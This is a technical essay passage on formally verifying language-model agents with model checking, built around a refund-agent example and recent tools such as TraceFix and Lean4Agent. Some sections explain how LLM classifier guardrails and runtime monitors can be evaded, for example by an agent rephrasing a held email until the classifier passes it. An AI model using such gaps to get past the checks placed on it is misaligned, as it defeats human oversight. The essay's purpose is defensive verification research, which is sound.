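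The new predicate also changes the alphabet by dividing small refunds into those that fit within the cap and those that exceed it. The same call for 60 can fit the first time and exceed the cap the second, so its class depends on the harness's state as well as on the string, as with the symbol `refund_repeat` from protocol learning. The solver removes impossible combinations, so on an order with no earlier refunds, every small refund fits.

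No reasonable number of predicates about the total alone or the amount alone could replace this one. Suppose the totals 60.00 and 60.01 were in the same class. A refund of 40.00 is allowed at 60.00 but not at 60.01, so the finite model could check the refund against 60.00, add it to 60.01, and exceed the cap by a cent. The same argument applies to every pair of neighbouring totals, so each of roughly 10,000 values would need its own class. If amounts could have any number of decimals, no finite number of classes would be enough.

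Abstracting each variable separately limits the choice of abstractions. In an example from Clarke and colleagues, two variables with three values each have nine pairs of values. There are 262,144 ways to map those pairs to four classes, but only 64 if each variable has its own map to two classes. Their method therefore groups variables that appear in the same conditions and abstracts each group as a whole.

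Language models may be particularly useful for finding such relations. In an example from *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026), the proof needed the relation y = x + 2, but the checker's own evidence consisted of facts about single bits, such as all six bits of y being 1. The method has a language model read the design and propose relations like y = x + 2, which the proof search can use.

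### Does the loop always finish?

If the program has finitely many concrete states, the loop must end, because it can split classes only until each has one member. On real programs, it usually ends much sooner. Clarke and colleagues checked a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 one-bit storage elements, which two existing model checkers had failed to verify. Their tool needed three refinement steps and found a previously unknown bug.

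With unlimited data, the loop may run forever, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. In the refund example, poor refinement could add "total above 60", then "total above 59", then "total above 58.50", each removing one spurious counterexample but leaving another. The verifier can stop the loop and supply the relation between total and amount by hand.

A language model can also do the refining. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that replaces one function of a program with a simplified version and refines it when the verifier returns a spurious counterexample. In one run, the first three versions each produced a counterexample that the real function could not cause. The fourth produced a real counterexample, in which the input was the smallest number it could hold, and the agent reported the program as unsafe. All four versions were valid over-approximations,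 so none of them hid the fault.

### Predicates about meaning

Suppose the shop also forbids sending any email that promises a refund before an employee has approved it. No solver can decide the predicate "the email promises a refund", but the developer can use a classifier, such as a second language model, to label each email yes or no. The developer can then make the harness hold every email labeled yes until an employee approves it.

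If the verifier assumes that the classifier is always right, the finite model has no step that sends an unapproved promise. But the classifier may return no for "We'll make this right by Friday, down to the last penny", and the harness will then send it. Because the model lacks that step, its results no longer apply to the real agent. People might also disagree about whether that sentence is a promise, but not about whether an amount is above 100.

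The verifier can let the classifier return either value for any email, as with any guardrail that runs a language model. This is sound, but the checker then correctly reports that an unapproved promise can go out. The check still shows which rules depend on the classifier. The refund rule, for instance, holds whatever the classifier returns.

Alternatively, the rule can refer to the classifier's verdict instead of the email's meaning: the harness never sends an email the classifier has marked as a promise unless an employee has approved it. The checker can prove this guarantee about the harness, although it isn't the one the shop originally wanted. The harness has to store the verdict together with the exact text. If it queries the classifier again before sending, random sampling may produce a different answer, and if it edits the email after classification, the verdict applies to a text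 the customer never receives.

The checker proves that every run obeys the rule unless the classifier misses a promise. The shop can also use a test set to estimate how often the classifier misses one. If the classifier misses one promise in 1,000 and the agent drafts 200 unapproved promises a year, the chance that at least one goes out that year is at most 200 × 0.001, or 20%.

This figure holds only if the agent's emails resemble the test set. The arbitrary model allows every email, including those the classifier always misses, and an attacker who can influence the agent's wording might find one. Retries make this worse if the harness reports held emails to the language model, which can then rephrase the promise until the classifier lets it through. I would therefore use an error rate for honest mistakes but not for anything an attacker could benefit from.

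### Judgements by language models in recent tools

Some recent tools, such as *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), use predicates about meaning extensively. *Lean4Agent* checks workflows, which are fixed graphs of steps that a language model carries out. Each step has preconditions and postconditions built from a library of predicates. `matchesJsonSchema` requires a value to fit a given schema, `containsSubstring` requires a text to contain a given phrase, and a custom predicate can hold a description in plain English. A language model writes the conditions from each step's instructions. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then verifies that the earlier steps establish whatever a later step requires. In one example, a step produces a list called `snippets`, but the next step expects fields called `passages` and `summary`, so Lean rejects the workflow before it runs.

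Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 workflows by hand, which contained 1,460 of these predicates. Lean or another program can check 1,302 of them, and the other 158 need a language model's judgement. They found 36 errors (2.47%) in how the language model had written the conditions, nearly all of which made a condition too permissive. Correcting the errors did not change whether any workflow passed.

However, Lean4Agent rests on almost the opposite of the arbitrary model. Its central assumption, LLMExec, is that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the postconditions. For the refund agent, this would mean that a step with the instruction "do not promise a refund" can produce an email without a promise. That may well be true, but the shop wants to know whether the step can also produce an email with one. A workflow that passes is consistent, and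 consistency does seem to help. Passing workflows solved 58.27% of a set of hard programming tasks on average, compared with 43.47% for failing ones. This is evidence of usefulness, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Wang and colleagues check the postconditions against the record after a run to find out whether the assumption held.

A missing predicate causes false alarms in predicate abstraction, but in Lean4Agent it can hide a fault, because Lean checks only the conditions that somebody has written. When Wang and colleagues removed the predicates about the workflow as a whole, 13 of 21 failing workflows passed.

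They also asked GPT-5.5 to score workflows directly. On the programming tasks, it gave scores of 2, 0 and 8 to the three workflows that had passed in Lean, and 4, 5 and 8 to the three that had failed. It did better on workflows for reading research papers. Six workflows per task are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results give little reason to replace explicit predicates with one overall judgement.

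Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, propose a way to record judgements that no solver can confirm. An agent breaks a question about a program into claims and separately grades the evidence for and against each claim as absent, weak or strong. Their worked example is a program that transfers money and relies on two libraries whose source code is unavailable. The agent first finds weak support for the claim that one library reads its input safely. It then learns that no later code checks the input, searches for a more specific kind of attack, and finds a security warning. The claim now has weak support and strong evidence against it.

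The grades can only rise, so each claim can change at most four times, and the seven claims in the example at most 28 times in total. Mitchell and Wang use this to prove that the analysis ends if the number of claims is limited and every call to the language model returns. They do not claim that its conclusions are sound. Strong support means that the agent found the evidence convincing, so if the agent consistently misjudges evidence, the analysis will still end but with the wrong grades.

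One of their refinements would suit a verifier because it records the basis for each piece of evidence, on a scale from a language model's unsupported opinion to a check by a person or a deterministic tool. In the refund agent's finite model, the verifier could fix a predicate's value only where a deterministic tool has proved it, and allow both values everywhere else. The language model's opinions would then help people decide what to investigate without removing any behaviour from the finite model.

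For the email rule, a simpler option is for the shop to have the language model choose from a fixed list of templates and the harness fill in the amount from the order record. The harness could then test "the email promises a refund" exactly, by checking whether the chosen template is one of those that contain a promise. The alphabet would need two email symbols instead of one, and customers would get less personal replies.

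## Why does branching on model outputs enlarge the state space?

Branching on model outputs enlarges the state space only when different outputs leave the agent in different states, because a model checker explores each state once, however many runs lead to it. Under the arbitrary model, the language model can return any of eight symbols at every call, so ten calls allow up to 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 sequences. The refund agent still has at most 24 states, because its harness discards most of the run's history.

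### Runs and states

Only 66,250,000 of the 8¹⁰ sequences of ten calls can occur, because an `answer`, a `refusal` or a third `malformed` ends the run. That is still more than 3 million sequences for each of the 20 states the agent can reach.

One customer's run might contain an order lookup, two emails and a refund of 40. Another might contain a question to the employee, a yes and a refund of 150. Both leave the agent awaiting the model with the flag at no and the count at 0, and the harness treats them identically from then on. When the checker reaches this state by the second route, it finds the state already recorded and doesn't explore it again. It discovers all 20 states within five steps, since the most distant ones need a question, a yes and three more outputs, and longer runs only revisit known states.

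Now suppose the verifier stores the full list of symbols in the state, perhaps as an audit log. No two sequences share a state any more, so by depth ten there are up to

1 + 8 + 8² + … + 8¹⁰ = (8¹¹ − 1)/7 = 1,227,133,513

states. The harness behaves exactly as before, but the checker explores the same situations again for every history that leads to them. Engineers call such growth the state explosion problem, and Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012), in *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem*, devote a chapter to it.

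Real agents also seem to have many runs but few states. *Automata from Agent Traces* merges the recorded runs in each of twelve public datasets into a single machine, and these machines have only 7 to 43 states.

### A calculator with one more choice

In an example from Learn TLA+'s *Nondeterminism*, a chapter of an online guide to the specification language, a user enters five digits and a calculator adds each one to a running sum. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible inputs, but the model checker TLC finds only 187 distinct states. The model stores only the sum and the number of digits so far, so 5 followed by 3 leads to the same state as 3 followed by 5. After n digits the sum has 9n + 1 possible values, which gives 1 + 10 + 19 + 28 + 37 + 46 = 141 states. Each of the last 46 also has a finished version, which brings the total to 187.

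The guide then lets the user choose whether to add, subtract or multiply each digit. This raises the number of distinct states to 16,551, about 89 times as many as before. Five additions can only produce sums from 0 to 45, but multiplication can reach 59,049 and subtraction can go below zero.

A button that leaves the sum unchanged would also give the user another choice at every step without adding states, because adding 0 already does the same thing. In the refund agent, `email` likewise adds a choice but no states, while `malformed` changes the retry count and so leads to new states.

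### What adds states to the refund agent

A larger alphabet, such as the earlier one with 10,006 symbols, gives the checker more transitions to try but doesn't by itself add states. The number of states grows when the harness stores which symbols it received.

Storing past model outputs can multiply the number of states. The harness that repeated a payment after a malformed reply had to store the last tool call. If a harness stores the last symbol of any kind, that value can be any of the eight symbols or "none yet", so the limit rises from 24 states to 24 × 9 = 216. If it stores up to the last three symbols, there are 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 possible histories and up to 14,040 states. If the verifier then doubles the alphabet to 16 symbols, the limit rises to 104,856.

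Storing information about past steps can enlarge the state space even if nothing uses that information. In an example from Learn TLA+'s *Optimizing Model Checking*, one process hands out seven numbers to three workers, which add them up, and TLC finds 8,241,961 distinct states. Adding a variable that records which process ran last raises the count to 23,582,803, although no process reads the variable.

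**Stored arguments.** A harness that ties each approval to a particular call has to store the approved order number and amount, which have 10¹⁴ possible combinations in whole cents. The verifier can instead store only whether an approval exists and use α to classify each new request by whether it matches the approved call. The same choice arises with smaller ranges. Learn TLA+ mentions beginners who model each server's load as a number from 0 to 100. Three servers then have 101³ = 1,030,301 combinations, compared with 8 if the model records only whether each server is overloaded.

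Each predicate, a yes-or-no condition that the finite model stores, can double the number of states, so ten extra predicates would raise the refund agent's limit to 24,576. The true number is usually lower. For example, the cap on each order's total needed the predicates "total equals 0", "total above 100" and "total plus amount above 100". Only five of their eight combinations are possible, because a total above 100 can't be 0 and adding a refund can't lower it.

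Suppose an agent with 24 states handles customers' messages in the order they arrive, and each message has one of four labels. A queue of up to three messages has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 possible contents, so the agent and its queue together have up to 24 × 85 = 2,040 states. With room for ten messages, the limit is 33,554,424. Most of this growth comes from tracking the order of the messages. Ten waiting messages can form 1,048,576 sequences of labels, but only 286 combinations if the model records just how many messages have each label.

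Four independent copies of the refund agent running concurrently have up to 24⁴ = 331,776 combined states, or 160,000 if the checker counts only the 20 reachable states of each copy. The checker also has to consider every order in which the copies can act. Learn TLA+ gives the example of three workers with two steps each, which can interleave in 6!/(2! · 2! · 2!) = 90 ways. In the guide's example with seven numbers, TLC generates 1.3 million states for two workers and 28.4 million for three, including repeats.

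This growth can limit what an author can check. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a protocol that keeps several agents' copies of a shared document consistent. With three agents, its TLA+ model has about 2,400 states. The author expects the rules to hold for ten agents because the specification treats all agents alike, but has not checked a ten-agent model.

If the four refund agents share one approval flag, the limit falls to 12⁴ × 2 = 41,472 states, because each copy now has only its own phase and retry count. The system is less safe, however:

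1. Copy A reads the flag, which is at yes.
2. Copy B reads the flag, which is still at yes.
3. Copy A pays 150 and resets the flag to no.
4. Copy B pays 5,000 with the flag at no.

This run breaks the refund rule. A checker can find it only if the finite model has a separate state between reading the flag and paying, and adding that state makes the model larger again.

### A finite alphabet does not make a finite model

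Without the calculator's limit of five inputs, the user could add 9 forever. The sum would have no maximum, so TLC would never finish, even though the alphabet contains only ten digits. The refund agent would have the same problem if its model stored the total amount paid since the shop opened.

Koohestani and colleagues, whose three flight-booking agents had different kinds of memory, show how the kind of memory determines an agent's possible runs. They describe a run by its trace, the sequence of inputs that the controller receives and actions that it takes, both from finite alphabets. The set of all possible traces then belongs to one of three classes from the theory of computation:

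| Memory that lasts between steps | Possible traces | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound | Regular language | Explore every state and decide safety |
| One call stack | Context-free language | Decide whether a bad state is reachable, with a pushdown checker |
| Unlimited reading and writing | Recursively enumerable language | Find some violations, but not always prove that none exists |

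A language here is a set of sequences. The refund agent's traces form a regular language, which is one that a finite automaton can recognise. The theorem for regular languages assumes that the language model gives every permitted action a probability above zero, so the possible traces are the same as under the arbitrary model. It also requires that concrete states in the same class permit the same abstract steps. If they don't, the finite model may allow extra traces.

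For a context-free example, suppose a customer returns a bundle that contains smaller bundles. The harness starts a subtask for each one and goes back to the parent task when the subtask ends. It keeps unfinished tasks on a stack, where it can add or remove only the top item. Since bundles, like the brackets in a recursive schema, can be nested to any depth, there are infinitely many possible stacks and a finite automaton is not enough. A pushdown checker avoids listing the stacks by finding every pair of control states where a subtask can start in the first and finish in the second. There are only finitely many such pairs.

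This takes longer than an ordinary search. The standard algorithms need time proportional to the cube of the number of control states, so doubling that number can make the check eight times slower. *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that no algorithm on a multitape Turing machine, a standard theoretical model of a computer, can run much faster than quadratic time. Even when agents have only one stack, no algorithm can decide in general whether two of them have the same possible traces.

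If the controller can freely read and write unlimited memory, a program can still list all the agent's possible traces and eventually find any that breaks a rule, but it may search forever if no such trace exists. Koohestani and colleagues recommend limiting the length of runs or building a finite abstraction. The abstraction can leave out the transcript and any notes that only the language model rereads, but it must keep notes that the harness acts on.

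A message queue can also provide unlimited memory. *Bounded Reachability Problems Are Decidable in FIFO Machines* (Bollig, Finkel and Suresh, 2022) shows this with a machine that has finitely many control states, one queue and five message labels. The queue stores two numbers as a row of *a*'s and a row of *b*'s, with markers around them. To add 1 to the first number, the machine moves each message from the front of the queue to the back and inserts one more *a* along the way. Two numbers that a program can raise, lower and compare with zero are enough for any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it reaches a given state. The problem becomes decidable if the queue has a maximum length.

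Agents with bounded memory still form a finite system when they run side by side, although the number of combined states can be up to the product of their individual state counts. If they share an unlimited store, the system can compute anything a general-purpose computer can, which none of the agents could do alone.

Koohestani and colleagues suggest that stack-based agents also stay in the same computational class when combined, provided each has its own stack. This claim needs caution because, as *Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems* (2014) notes, reachability is undecidable for systems with two or more stacks. Two stacks can imitate a computer's memory, with one holding everything to the left of the current position and the other everything to the right. If two stack-based refund agents exchange messages, a checker that can decide each agent's safety separately may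 be unable to decide the safety of the pair.

### TraceFix

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how large these models become for groups of language-model agents. Given a task in plain English, such as having several researchers write a survey together, Claude Opus 4.6 lists the agents, the messages they may exchange and the locks they share, each of which only one agent can hold at a time. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a programming notation that translates into TLA+, and TLC checks the result. If TLC finds a violation, Claude uses the counterexample to repair the steps.

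PlusCal's `either`/`or` construct represents the language model's decisions. If a reviewer may approve a draft or ask for changes, TLC explores both branches with every order of the other agents' steps, even if the language model would nearly always approve. Messages carry labels from a fixed list, such as `submit`, `accept` and `revise`, so the finite model omits their text. Each queue holds at most three messages by default. TLC reports any run that would exceed this limit as a violation, so the limit doesn't hide behaviour.

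TLC checked for deadlock, in which agents wait for each other forever, and for two agents holding the same lock. It also checked that finished agents held no locks and had no unread messages. Xia and colleagues did not check that every run ends, because a reviewer may legitimately keep asking for revisions.

They tested the pipeline on 48 tasks from 16 scenarios, with three to seven agents each. The final models had between 30 and 7.7 million distinct states, and TLC checked each in under 60 seconds, usually in less than one. Four scenarios show how differently the state space can grow:

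| Scenario | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code modules, locks only | 525 | 33,000 | 2.1 million |
| Dining philosophers, locks only | 336 | 17,000 | 867,000 |
| Survey paper, locks and messages | 434 | 72,000 | 7.7 million |
| Database migration, locks and messages | 122 | 1,100 | 12,000 |

With shared code modules, each extra agent multiplies the number of states by about eight, as expected for independent copies. The database migration's state space grows much more slowly, even though its largest version has 20 message channels. The migration's stages must run in a strict order, which probably leaves the agents few chances to act independently. Messages can therefore reduce the number of states by making agents wait, although they add states when they queue up in different orders.

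Xia and colleagues conclude that checking time does not track the number of states. That seems too strong, since all three tasks that took more than 30 seconds had over 2 million states. But a task with 2.1 million states took 57 seconds and the one with 7.7 million took 45, so the number of states isn't the only factor.

Thirty of the 48 protocols passed at the first attempt, and the rest needed one to four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 hard tasks passed at the first attempt. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. In seven of those 20 cases, an agent chose an `either`/`or` branch before checking whether the message it needed was available, and then waited forever. In another six, an agent at the centre of the group stopped too early.

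The survey task had a fault of the latter kind, which TLC found with a 97-step counterexample. A data analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. When the reviewer asked one researcher for a revision, the researcher sent the analyst another request and waited for an answer. The reviewer waited for the revised section, and the editor waited for the reviewer. The repaired analyst keeps working until every researcher reports that it has finished.

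Five more repair attempts followed a timeout in TLC. In these, the pipeline lowered the queue limit or simplified the retry logic, which makes the model smaller but may remove behaviour that the task needs. Xia and colleagues separately reran five hard tasks with limits of 3, 5 and 7 messages. Four passed at every limit, but the fifth, a manufacturing task, timed out after 300 seconds even with a limit of 3, so its earlier result in under 60 seconds probably depended on a smaller model. Dantas and colleagues found that none of the approaches they reviewed was sound, complete and scalable while also preserving the meaning of the requirements and the agent's usefulness.

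### Why deadlocks remained after verification

Xia and colleagues tested whether verification helped real agents by running 15 tasks with two versions of each protocol, one that had passed TLC and one that had failed. Across 270 runs, 31.1% of those with the failed versions ended in deadlock or livelock (endless activity without progress), compared with 14.1% of those with the verified versions. Verification helped most when the experimenters deliberately made tools fail, because failures trigger the retries in which many of these faults occur.

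The remaining failures don't contradict TLC's result, because the running system could do things that the finite model could not. The pipeline copies each agent's verified steps into its prompt, and a monitor checks every message and lock request. The monitor rejects undeclared channels, locks and labels, but it accepts permitted operations in any order. Only the prompt specifies their order.

Suppose two refund agents share a lock on an order and a lock on the shop's payment account. In the verified protocol, both take the order lock first, so whichever agent gets it can then take the account lock. At runtime, one agent takes the order lock, but the other takes the account lock without first taking the order lock. Each now waits for the lock the other holds. The monitor allows all four requests because both agents may use both locks.

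The finite model therefore does not cover every concrete step, as it must. TraceFix lets the language model choose freely at each `either`/`or` but assumes that it follows the written steps everywhere else. If the finite model had allowed any permitted operation at any moment, TLC would have reported this deadlock.

Xia and colleagues propose that the monitor also track each agent's position in its verified steps and reject operations that come too early, so that the order would depend on ordinary code. Their other experiments suggest that overly rigid enforcement could make agents less useful. In a comparison with GPT-5 mini on all 48 tasks, a stricter mediator that handled every lock and message for the agents had deadlocks or livelocks in 4.5% of runs, compared with 8.8% for the monitor. But only 44.7% of the mediator's runs met every objective, compared with 81.5% for the monitor, because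 the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

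## Which reductions shrink the model, and what does each preserve?

Reductions remove differences that are irrelevant to the rule being checked, such as which of ten orders the shop has refunded or which of two independent agents acted first. Such differences cause much of the growth in these models. Some reductions are exact, meaning that every formula over the labels the verifier keeps has the same truth value in the small finite model as in the large one. Others only over-approximate the large model.

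### Merging symbols

The simplest reduction merges symbols that have the same successors and labels in every state. For the refund rule, this reduces eight symbols to six, so the checker tries 36 combinations of state and symbol instead of 48, but all 20 states remain.

The number of states falls only if the finite model stores less. If the harness stores the last symbol, merging symbols lowers the limit from 216 states to 24 × 7 = 168. But storing the symbol also means that `lookup` and `email` lead to different states, so before merging them, the verifier has to confirm that the harness never treats the two stored values differently.

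Symbol merging is exact. A counterexample will contain a step marked "lookup or email", and an engineer can reproduce it with either one.

### Partition refinement

Two states are bisimilar if every step from one has a matching step from the other that carries the same labels and leads to a bisimilar state. Merging all bisimilar states preserves the truth of every CTL\* formula over the labels and gives the smallest model bisimilar to the original.

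Paige and Tarjan (1987), in *Three Partition Refinement Algorithms*, give a fast way to find it. Their algorithm starts with a few large blocks of states and splits them. A block B is stable with respect to a block S if all of B's states have a step into S, or none do:

B ⊆ E⁻¹(S) or B ∩ E⁻¹(S) = ∅

Here E⁻¹(S) is the set of states with a step into S. The algorithm splits unstable blocks until every block is stable with respect to every block, including itself. Paige and Tarjan prove that the coarsest stable refinement is unique, so the order of the splits doesn't affect the result.

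The refund agent is small enough to reduce by hand. Suppose the verifier labels only the steps that pay a large refund, and each label records whether the flag was yes. All 20 states start in one block.

1. Only three states have a step that pays a large refund: those in which the agent awaits the model with the flag at yes. They form their own block, which leaves 17 states.
2. Of those 17, the six in which the agent awaits a human can step into the new block, because the employee may say yes. That leaves 11.
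3. Of those 11, the three in which the agent awaits the model with the flag at no can call `ask_human`. The eight finished states can't.

No block needs another split, so four states replace 20.

The reduced model drops the retry count. A malformed output ends the run at a count of 2 but not at 0, yet the run can either end or continue from both counts, since the language model can end it at 0 by answering and continue it at 2 with an order lookup. The labels don't record which kind of output ended or continued the run. If the shop wants to check that the third malformed output ends the run, the verifier has to label malformed outputs, which keeps the counts separate.

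For a model with n states and m transitions, the algorithm takes time proportional to m log n, while an earlier one took time proportional to m × n. With a million states and ten million transitions, that is roughly 200 million operations instead of 10 trillion, ignoring constant factors. But the algorithm needs the complete model, and a checker that has built the complete model could already have checked the refund rule. Partition refinement is more useful for a component that will be combined with others. Four independent refund agents with 20 states each have 20⁴ = 160,000 combined states, but only 4⁴ = 256 if the verifier first reduces each agent to 4 states. If the agents share anything, such as an approval flag, the steps that read or change it need labels too.

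### Removing variables

Cone-of-influence reduction removes variables by working from the program text, without building the state space. The verifier keeps every variable that the rule mentions, repeatedly adds every variable that can influence a kept one until there are none left to add, and then removes the rest.

For the refund rule, the dependency analysis keeps all three of the agent's variables. Payments depend on the flag and the phase, and the phase depends on the retry count because the third malformed output ends the run. Partition refinement showed that the count makes no difference to this rule, but a dependency analysis can't detect that. It does remove an audit log that the harness writes but never reads. If the harness rereads the last entry after a parse failure, as in the repeated payment, the verifier has to keep that entry.

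The reduction is exact for formulas over the kept variables, but the analysis must include indirect influence. For example, a log that fills the disk and halts the harness affects every other variable.

A variable may also matter during only part of a run. The employee's answer overwrites the approval flag, so the flag's old value is irrelevant while the agent waits for a human. After the run ends, neither the flag nor the count matters. If the verifier resets each value to a default when no later step will read it, the six awaiting-human states become three and the eight finished states become one. This reduces the refund agent from 20 states to 10, and checking the refund rule still gives the same result.

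### Counters that stop at a threshold

Suppose the harness counts refunds since the shop opened and warns a manager about each one from the third onwards. The counter has no maximum, so the state space is infinite. But the harness checks only whether the count has reached 3, and all counts of 3 or more give the same result from then on. The verifier can therefore use the values 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more", which gives at most 24 × 4 = 96 states.

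Merging all refund counts of 3 or more into one value is exact if the program only raises or resets the counter and neither the program nor the rule compares it with a number above 3. Cancellations break this condition because they subtract one from the counter. After a cancellation, "3 or more" may become 2 or stay the same, so the finite model needs both steps. The checker may then report a run in which the warnings stop after five refunds and one cancellation, although the real count is still 4. Safety properties proved on the model still hold for the program, but some counterexamples are spurious.

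Off-by-one errors in a counter's range are easy to make. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) describes a model of a flow-control protocol that numbers its messages, resends lost ones and restarts from 0 after the highest number. In the first version of the model, the numbers wrapped around one step too early, and the receiver accepted a resent message as a new one. The protocol's description had the right range, so the error was in the model.

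### Text that the harness only forwards

The body of an email can be any string, but the refund harness only passes it on. A program is data-independent with respect to a type of value if it can only input, output and copy values of that type and test whether two of them are equal. Lazić, Newcomb and Roscoe, in *On model checking data-independent systems with arrays without reset*, trace the idea of exploiting data independence to Pierre Wolper's 1986 work.

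For such a program, only the number of possible values matters. A one-to-one map between two sets of the same size keeps equal values equal and different values different, so every equality test gives the same result, and each run over one set becomes a run over the other. A few tokens can therefore stand for all strings, as long as there are enough of them.

Three distinct message values are enough to check that a flow-control protocol delivers everything in order, a result that Holzmann credits to Wolper. The sender transmits an endless stream of white messages and inserts one red and one blue message at arbitrary points. The checker tests that neither coloured message gets lost and that the blue one never overtakes the red one. The protocol's behaviour doesn't depend on the colours, and the coloured messages can appear anywhere in the stream, so the result holds for any two messages.

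The refund agent could use the same test for an outbox. Suppose the harness holds up to three emails in a queue while the mail server is down. With three colours, the queue has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible contents, whatever the customers and the language model write.

Using too few tokens is worse than using too many, because the finite model can then omit real behaviour. Suppose the outbox also drops an email if it is identical to the previous one. With a single token, every email is identical to the previous one, so the checker never explores the case in which two different emails go out. Even if it finds no violations, the real system may still have some.

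*Better Verification Through Symmetry* (Ip and Dill, 1993) proves that a sufficient number of values always exists for a finite system that never uses them as array indices. This number depends on how many different values one state can hold. In a protocol that keeps several processors' memory caches consistent, for instance, the bound is the number of processors plus one, multiplied by the number of addresses. Ip and Dill's verifier, Murφ, finds the reduced state space automatically.

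Order numbers can also be replaced with a few tokens. Suppose the harness ties each approval to an order and pays a large refund only if the requested order equals the approved one. The approved order is "none" or one of 10⁸ numbers, which gives about 1.2 billion combinations with the phase and the retry count. But each decision involves only two order numbers, one stored and one in the new request, so two tokens are enough. The approved order then has three possible values, "none" and the two tokens, which leaves 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. This works only if the harness doesn't inspect the digits of the number. If it treats orders that begin with 9 differently, the verifier also needs a predicate for that test.

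The refund amount does not qualify, because the harness compares it with 100. *An expectation transformer approach to predicate abstraction and data independence for probabilistic programs* (2010) uses a looser definition that also allows order comparisons between values, such as whether a refund exceeds the order's price. The map between the two sets must then also preserve order. This definition still excludes operations on specific values, so the test against 100 needs predicate abstraction.

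Reduction is harder when the harness keeps a table of the latest message for each order. An entry may go unread for a long time and then matter again, so no fixed number of tokens obviously covers the whole table. Lazić and colleagues give a procedure that always terminates for programs that read and write single entries. If it confirms that a property holds on every run, the result is valid for any number of orders and any set of messages, though the procedure may also raise false alarms. They used it to verify a memory system built from unreliable parts, for every memory size. The procedure doesn't cover programs that overwrite the whole table in one step, so a harness that clears its table overnight would need a different method.

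### Keeping track of where text came from

Some rules depend on a text's origin and not its content. For instance, the shop may require that emails go only to addresses from its own records:

**G** (sent → trusted_address)

The verifier can replace each address with a label, trusted or untrusted, much as Holzmann's messages carry a colour. Copying a text copies its label, and joining two texts gives an untrusted result if either part was untrusted. Everything the language model writes after reading a customer's message counts as untrusted, because under the arbitrary model the message could have determined every word. If the harness stores one address, which may be missing, trusted or untrusted, there are at most 24 × 3 = 72 states.

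The refund agent fails this rule at its first email because the language model supplies the `to` argument. The developer can make the harness compare that argument with the address on the order and send the email only if they match. After a match, the harness may treat the argument as trusted because it is the same string as the trusted address on the order. Data independence also allows this equality test.

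The scheme breaks when the harness inspects the text. Suppose the harness searches the customer's message for the words "other address" and, if it finds them, switches to the second address in the customer's account. A label doesn't contain the message's text, so the verifier has to either allow both outcomes or add a predicate that records whether the message contains those words.

The other, less visible problem is that the customer's text can determine where the email goes without breaking the rule. Both addresses come from the shop's records, so both are labeled trusted, but an attacker who controls the second address could exploit the choice between them. To catch this, the verifier has to mark a value as untrusted whenever untrusted text determined which branch produced it. These stricter labels are safer but produce more false alarms, because many harmless choices depend on what the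 customer wrote.

### Interchangeable orders

Suppose the harness keeps a refunded flag for each of ten orders so that it never refunds one twice. The flags have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so with the agent's 24 states the model has at most 24,576 states. If the harness treats all orders alike, a state where orders 3 and 7 have been refunded behaves just like the matching state where orders 1 and 2 have. It is then enough to track the number of refunded orders, from 0 to 10, which lowers the limit to 11 × 24 = 264 states.

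Only the harness and the rule have to be symmetric across the ten orders. A real language model may well treat the orders differently, but this doesn't matter because the arbitrary model allows the same requests for each.

Ip and Dill made that condition easy to check with a data type called a scalarset. A program may assign scalarset values, test them for equality and use them to index an array, but it may not do arithmetic on them, compare their sizes or name a particular value. *Exploiting Symmetry*, a guide to the model checker SMV, sets similar rules. The refund agent's harness would break these rules if it processed the lowest order number first or had a special case for a test order.

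Murφ converts each new state into a representative of its class before checking for it among the states already visited. For the refund flags, the representative could list all the refunded orders first. Ip and Dill prove that the reduced search reaches an error or a deadlock exactly when the full search would.

Finding the representative can be expensive when a state contains several kinds of interchangeable object that refer to each other. Ip and Dill therefore also tried a cheaper conversion, which may keep a few representatives per class. They measured both on a cache protocol from Stanford:

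| Processing nodes | No reduction | One representative per class | A few representatives per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,694 states, 12 seconds | 425 states, 48 seconds | 429 states, 7 seconds |
| 3 | 91,254 states, 23 minutes | 7,741 states, 4.5 hours | 9,002 states, 13 minutes |
| 4 | ran out of memory (80 MB) | over 36 hours | 206,169 states, 36 hours |

The comparison is still useful, although the hardware is long obsolete. The strictest reduction produced the smallest state space but took almost twelve times as long as no reduction. The refund flags avoid this slowdown because counting them is trivial.

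The rule must also treat all orders alike, as "no order gets two refunds" does but "order 7 never gets a refund" doesn't. *Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry* lists rules that break symmetry as one of two practical obstacles, along with systems that have little symmetry. To check the rule about order 7, the verifier can track that order's flag separately and keep only a count for the other nine, which gives 2 × 10 × 24 = 480 states. If the harness's treatment of one order never depends on the others, the verifier needs only 48 states to check for double refunds, because it can track a single arbitrary order, as with the cap on each order's total.

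When agents are interchangeable, the model has a symmetry that *New Techniques for Symmetry Reduction in Model Checking* (1999) treats as redundancy. For four independent, interchangeable refund agents with 20 states each, only the number of agents in each state matters, so 160,000 combined states become 8,855. If the verifier has already minimised each agent to four states, 256 combined states become 35. Symmetry reduces the computation needed to check a model with ten agents, but it doesn't by itself extend a result from three agents to ten.

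### Independent steps of concurrent agents

If ten agents each send one email that no other agent reads, they can act in 10! = 3,628,800 orders and pass through 1,024 combinations of sent and unsent. All the orders end in the same state, and partial-order reduction explores only one of them, which passes through 11 states. Symmetry reduction would also leave 11 states, but only if the agents were identical, which partial-order reduction doesn't require.

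Two steps are independent if neither can enable or disable the other and both orders lead to the same state. In *A Partial Approach to Model Checking*, Godefroid and Wolper call it silly to explore all n! orders of n concurrent events. For five dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about sharing forks, their method needs 72 states and 83 transitions instead of 2,163 and 8,770.

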